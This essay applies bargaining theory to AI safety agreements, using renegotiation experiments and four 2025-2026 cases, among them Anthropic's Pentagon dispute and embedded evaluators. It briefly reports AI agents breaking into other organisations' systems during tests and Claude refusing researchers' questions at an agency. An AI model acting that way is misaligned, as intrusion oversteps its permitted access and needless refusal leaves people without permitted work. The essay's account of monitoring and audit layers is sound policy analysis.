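In 2014 David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn tested whether the chance to renegotiate, and so forgive cheating, undermines the threat of punishment. In their game, cooperation could last only if both players understood that cheating would be punished. Credible threats made before play were the most effective messages, and promises also helped. The chance to renegotiate led to more cooperation, although some theories predict the opposite. This is encouraging for a safety agreement, because its parties need to keep talking after a breach.

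### Agreements between AI agents

In a 2022 study, Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell trained AI agents by trial and error on games in which each agent gains by exploiting the others, including the prisoner's dilemma and simulations of traffic and pollution. The agents could sign contracts that moved rewards between them under agreed conditions. The researchers proved that if the agents can see everything and have enough contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward. Agents trained with contracts learned to cooperate. But the contracts were binding, so the study doesn't show what happens when an agent can reopen one.

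A 2023 follow-up by some of the same researchers added contracts and a judge to language-model agents playing Minecraft, which led to better outcomes in preliminary tests. In a 2025 paper, Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play repeated games against each other and against people. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after the other player defected once, a punishment that people who could talk would want to abandon. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently.

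None of these three studies was designed to test hold-up. Researchers could adapt the Stockholm game to do so by having one agent promise a fair split, letting its partner sink the 60, and then giving the first agent a better outside option before it pays. They could run the test hundreds of times, changing only the outside option. They would also have to disguise the game, because a language model may have been trained on descriptions of it and repeat the behaviour they report.

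### From students to companies and governments

Experiments can isolate causes in a way that records of real contracts can't. Bartling and Schmidt gave their students the same payoffs with and without a signed contract, which nobody could do with a water company and its concession. It is much less certain whether the effects would be as large outside the laboratory.

Ellingsen and Johannesson estimate that breaking one's word felt as bad as losing about 24 kronor, with a plausible range from 4 to 44, and they ask whether this feeling is fixed or grows with the money at stake. If it is fixed, it would not matter to an Operator that stood to gain millions. The students also played with their own money, while a manager who breaks a promise may be serving shareholders, and a government may not feel bound by what its predecessor promised. On the other hand, most of these experiments removed reputation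 by keeping people anonymous and changing their partners, whereas states and large companies have to deal with each other again.

Evidence from real trade is mixed. Bartling and Schmidt cite a field experiment in India by Rajkamal Iyer and Antoinette Schoar, in which wholesalers of custom-made pens often refused to renegotiate the price when someone tried to hold them up. But the operators of the Latin American concessions that Guasch studied showed little reluctance to renegotiate their contracts.

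## What happened when real AI commitments came under pressure?

AI companies have already rewritten, dropped and fought over commitments with billions of dollars at stake, which no experiment with students can reproduce. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 left enough of a record to compare with the theory: a commercial contract, a defence contract, one company's policy and a set of public pledges. All four were written in ordinary language, not as formally verified specifications, so people had to judge whether anyone had broken them.

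### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI was a small research lab. It went on to invest more than $13 billion, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. In return, Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue.

Under one clause, Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies defined as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* explains that OpenAI's board could declare AGI, so OpenAI held the residual control right over the question that mattered most to Microsoft. The programmer Simon Willison recounts a press report that a 2023 agreement instead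 tied AGI to profit, which is easier to measure than general intelligence but is not the same thing. Under the reported agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion.

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to remove the cap on its investors' returns and turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft agreed to support this after nearly a year of difficult talks. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify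 any declaration of AGI.

Those terms lasted six months. OpenAI planned to sell products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft feared this would breach the Azure contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the Amazon arrangement was worth $50 billion and that Microsoft had considered suing. OpenAI (2026) announced the amended agreement on 27 April.

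| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AGI | Several rights end once a panel verifies it | None |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, at the same rate, with a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models | None |
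| Where OpenAI may sell | Access for developers only through Azure | Any cloud, but Azure first |

OpenAI's bargaining position had become much stronger. By April 2026 it was worth $852 billion, and other large companies were competing to host its products. Microsoft's fallback had also improved. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that by June Microsoft was offering its own frontier models. The pattern resembles Vernon's obsolescing bargain, with Microsoft as the mining company that has already invested. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the April amendment as at least the third since the start of 2025.

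But Microsoft gave up exclusivity "in return for certainty", a person familiar with its position told the newspaper. Since October, its rights to the models had been secure until 2032, so the certainty it gained in April mainly concerned the revenue share. Its threat to sue was also different from hold-up, because it demanded only what the companies had already agreed to. OpenAI had to compensate Microsoft to end exclusivity, much as one party must compensate the other in Edlin and Reichelstein's model when a court will order performance.

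The amendment is therefore best described as a change by consent, negotiated in the shadow of a lawsuit. A simpler explanation doesn't require a shift in leverage. OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply, so letting it use other clouds created new value, and Microsoft owned about a quarter of the company that would gain. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 30 September, compared with $24.1 billion in the previous fiscal year. Microsoft did well after the change, but these figures aren't enough to determine what it would have earned under the old terms.

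For a safety specification, what happened to the AGI clause matters more than the money. The companies tried to determine whether AGI had been reached using a board's declaration, a profit figure and an expert panel, and finally replaced that test with calendar dates. Anyone can check a date, but the parties to a safety specification could not copy this solution, because their limits are meant to depend on what the AI can do.

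### A customer that could punish its supplier

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused two of these uses, domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

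Accounts differ on who was trying to change the terms. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says Anthropic insisted on "maintaining" limits on the government's use, which would mean the department reopened the deal. Press Rundown describes Anthropic as seeking assurances in talks over how the department could deploy the models.

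When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* notes that he issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026. The designation allowed the department to stop using Claude and to stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

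Both sides had invested in the relationship. Anthropic had a government version of its model, ClaudeGov, and the department had integrated Claude into its systems. The sums are unclear, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the department's deadline for ending all work that involved Anthropic. The department allowed itself almost seven months to leave, so it probably couldn't switch suppliers easily.

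The earlier bargaining models assume that the market or the technology sets each party's outside option. Here one party used its legal powers to make the other's outside option worse. In the grid example, if the Authority could bar enough other customers from dealing with the Operator to cut the Operator's outside option after the closure from 60 to zero, the Nash solution would give the Operator 45 instead of 75, which restores the original split. The same power could overturn a fair deal. If the Authority had reopened its control room and could again get 20 alone, the threat to use this power would reduce the Operator's share to 40. This calculation is an inference, and a court might limit such a power.

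The department relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged it on each in a separate court. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under the first statute, which concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a system, and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

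On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. It held that the statute behind this designation covers the risk from any supplier, hostile or not. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

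On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it. On 18 November, the government replied that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation remained in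 force.

In the theory's terms, this was an attempt at renegotiation under pressure that ended in exit. It was probably not hold-up, since the department's leverage came from its power over contractors and not from money that Anthropic could not recover. The two courts in effect support different explanations. The California judge saw punishment for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy, a political motive outside the bargaining models. The Washington majority found that the order had nothing to do with those statements and was prompted by Anthropic's refusal of a specific contract term. That finding helped the government win, but it also best fits renegotiation under pressure, since a lawful threat is still a threat.

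Bargaining theory also predicts that two parties who would gain from working together will reach a deal, but Anthropic and the department did not. There was still something to gain, since the department remained interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities. Perhaps neither could accept money to change its position on surveillance or weapons. Each may also have been considering how the outcome would affect others who were watching. The former officials warn that the designation could discourage other developers from setting limits, and a department that wanted unrestricted use from all its suppliers might welcome that effect.

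### A promise with no other party

Anthropic had loosened one of its own commitments in the same week. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes how the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. The original text said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

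Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Anthropic also argued that a single company may be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable governments. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces some firm commitments with goals against which the company will publicly grade itself.

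Critics objected that people had trusted Anthropic's old policy because it sounded binding. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a promise to pause only if competitors also pause is much weaker than the promise many readers thought Anthropic had made, and some doubted that the earlier wording meant this.

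Anthropic made this commitment alone, so it had no other party to renegotiate with. Staff may have joined Anthropic and customers may have chosen it because of the pledge, but none of them had a right to refuse the amendment or claim damages. The change is closest to exit. It also fits the participation constraint, because a company loses more by pausing when its competitors are advancing quickly, and Anthropic had no partner whose future cooperation it would lose by breaking the promise.

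Anthropic seems to have made the change mostly because it had revised its view of what others would do. If it had instead learned that its models were less dangerous than it had feared, or that the safeguards did not work, one would expect it to stop recommending the strict measures. It kept them as recommendations for everyone, which suggests that it still considered them worthwhile if others adopted them too. In the same year, ARIA's programme director also concluded that timely international agreement had become less likely. The countries Barrett describes reason similarly about complying alone.

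The Pentagon dispute is harder to explain by leverage. Three days after Anthropic dropped a limit on its own training, Hegseth announced that the company would be punished for keeping limits on how a customer could use its AI. Giving way would have preserved a large contract and avoided a long lawsuit, so if leverage alone decided such matters, Anthropic would have yielded there too. It may have cared more about the two uses it restricted, or expected yielding to do it more harm with its staff and other customers, but the cases don't show which.

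### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge on 12 September.

On 29 September the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord with four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the audits and enforce any repairs. Trump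 called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

The accord is less demanding than the pledges were. A company that had pledged to hire an external auditor and give it the same access to its work as an employee could comply with the accord by hiring the auditor, but fall short of its pledge by withholding that access.

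Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and will publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and not hold equity in the company they assess. However, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

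OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, just over two months after Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access Altman promised. He says OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord, a claim he finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's pledge.

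This looks like a contract reference point, as in the experiments on flexible contracts, except that here the company that made the promise pointed to the weaker standard. It also fits Barrett's conclusion that agreements joined by nearly everyone tend to require little. But OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and Mowshowitz himself hopes the pilot will be a bridge. Contracts that let outsiders see trade secrets also take time to write, so if later phases bring employee-level access, the delay had only practical causes.

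OpenAI also dismissed three employees in the autumn. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which carries CNBC's reporting. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive company information. A company that had just suffered a serious security failure would have reason to enforce such rules strictly, and outsiders cannot tell from the public statements which version is right.

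The companies had invested little in these pledges, so breaking them would mostly hurt their reputations. The evaluators are more exposed because they have to hire staff and learn one company's systems, and much of that effort would be worth little if the company withdrew access. Companies also keep considerable control over what the evaluators can see, which risks they study and what they may publish. Apollo Research, which does this work, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if access or resources are too limited, or if the findings carry little weight in the companies' decisions.

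If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI did less than it promised without changing the promise. No company has formally changed its pledge, so this is not a case of consent, pressure or exit, and the theory covers it less fully. Nobody outside OpenAI had a contract to enforce.

The law may still make it riskier for companies to abandon their commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can, over time, define reasonable conduct even for companies that did not sign. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A broken public pledge could draw its attention, although the accord gives the commission no role. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. A federal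 task force on AI is due to report in early February 2027.

### How much four cases can show

Only the Microsoft amendment ended with both sides accepting new terms. It was also the only case in which each party had rights that a court would enforce and something valuable to trade. That fits the theory, but four cases are far too few to test it, and they differ in many other ways. For example, a dispute about revenue is easier to settle with money than a dispute about autonomous weapons.

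The cases are also not independent. Anthropic appears in three of them and OpenAI in two. All four took place in the United States within about a year, while both companies were growing very quickly and the same administration was in office. A change in politics or in the market could have affected them all at once.

Journalists write about broken promises and lawsuits but rarely about contracts that both sides keep, so these cases may make commitments look more fragile than they are. The sample also misses private contracts that companies amend without announcing it, which biases it in the opposite direction. Guasch could calculate how often concessions were renegotiated because he also counted those that were not. A comparable rate for AI would require a list of agreements compiled as they are signed, recording the terms, the sunk costs and each side's alternatives on that date.
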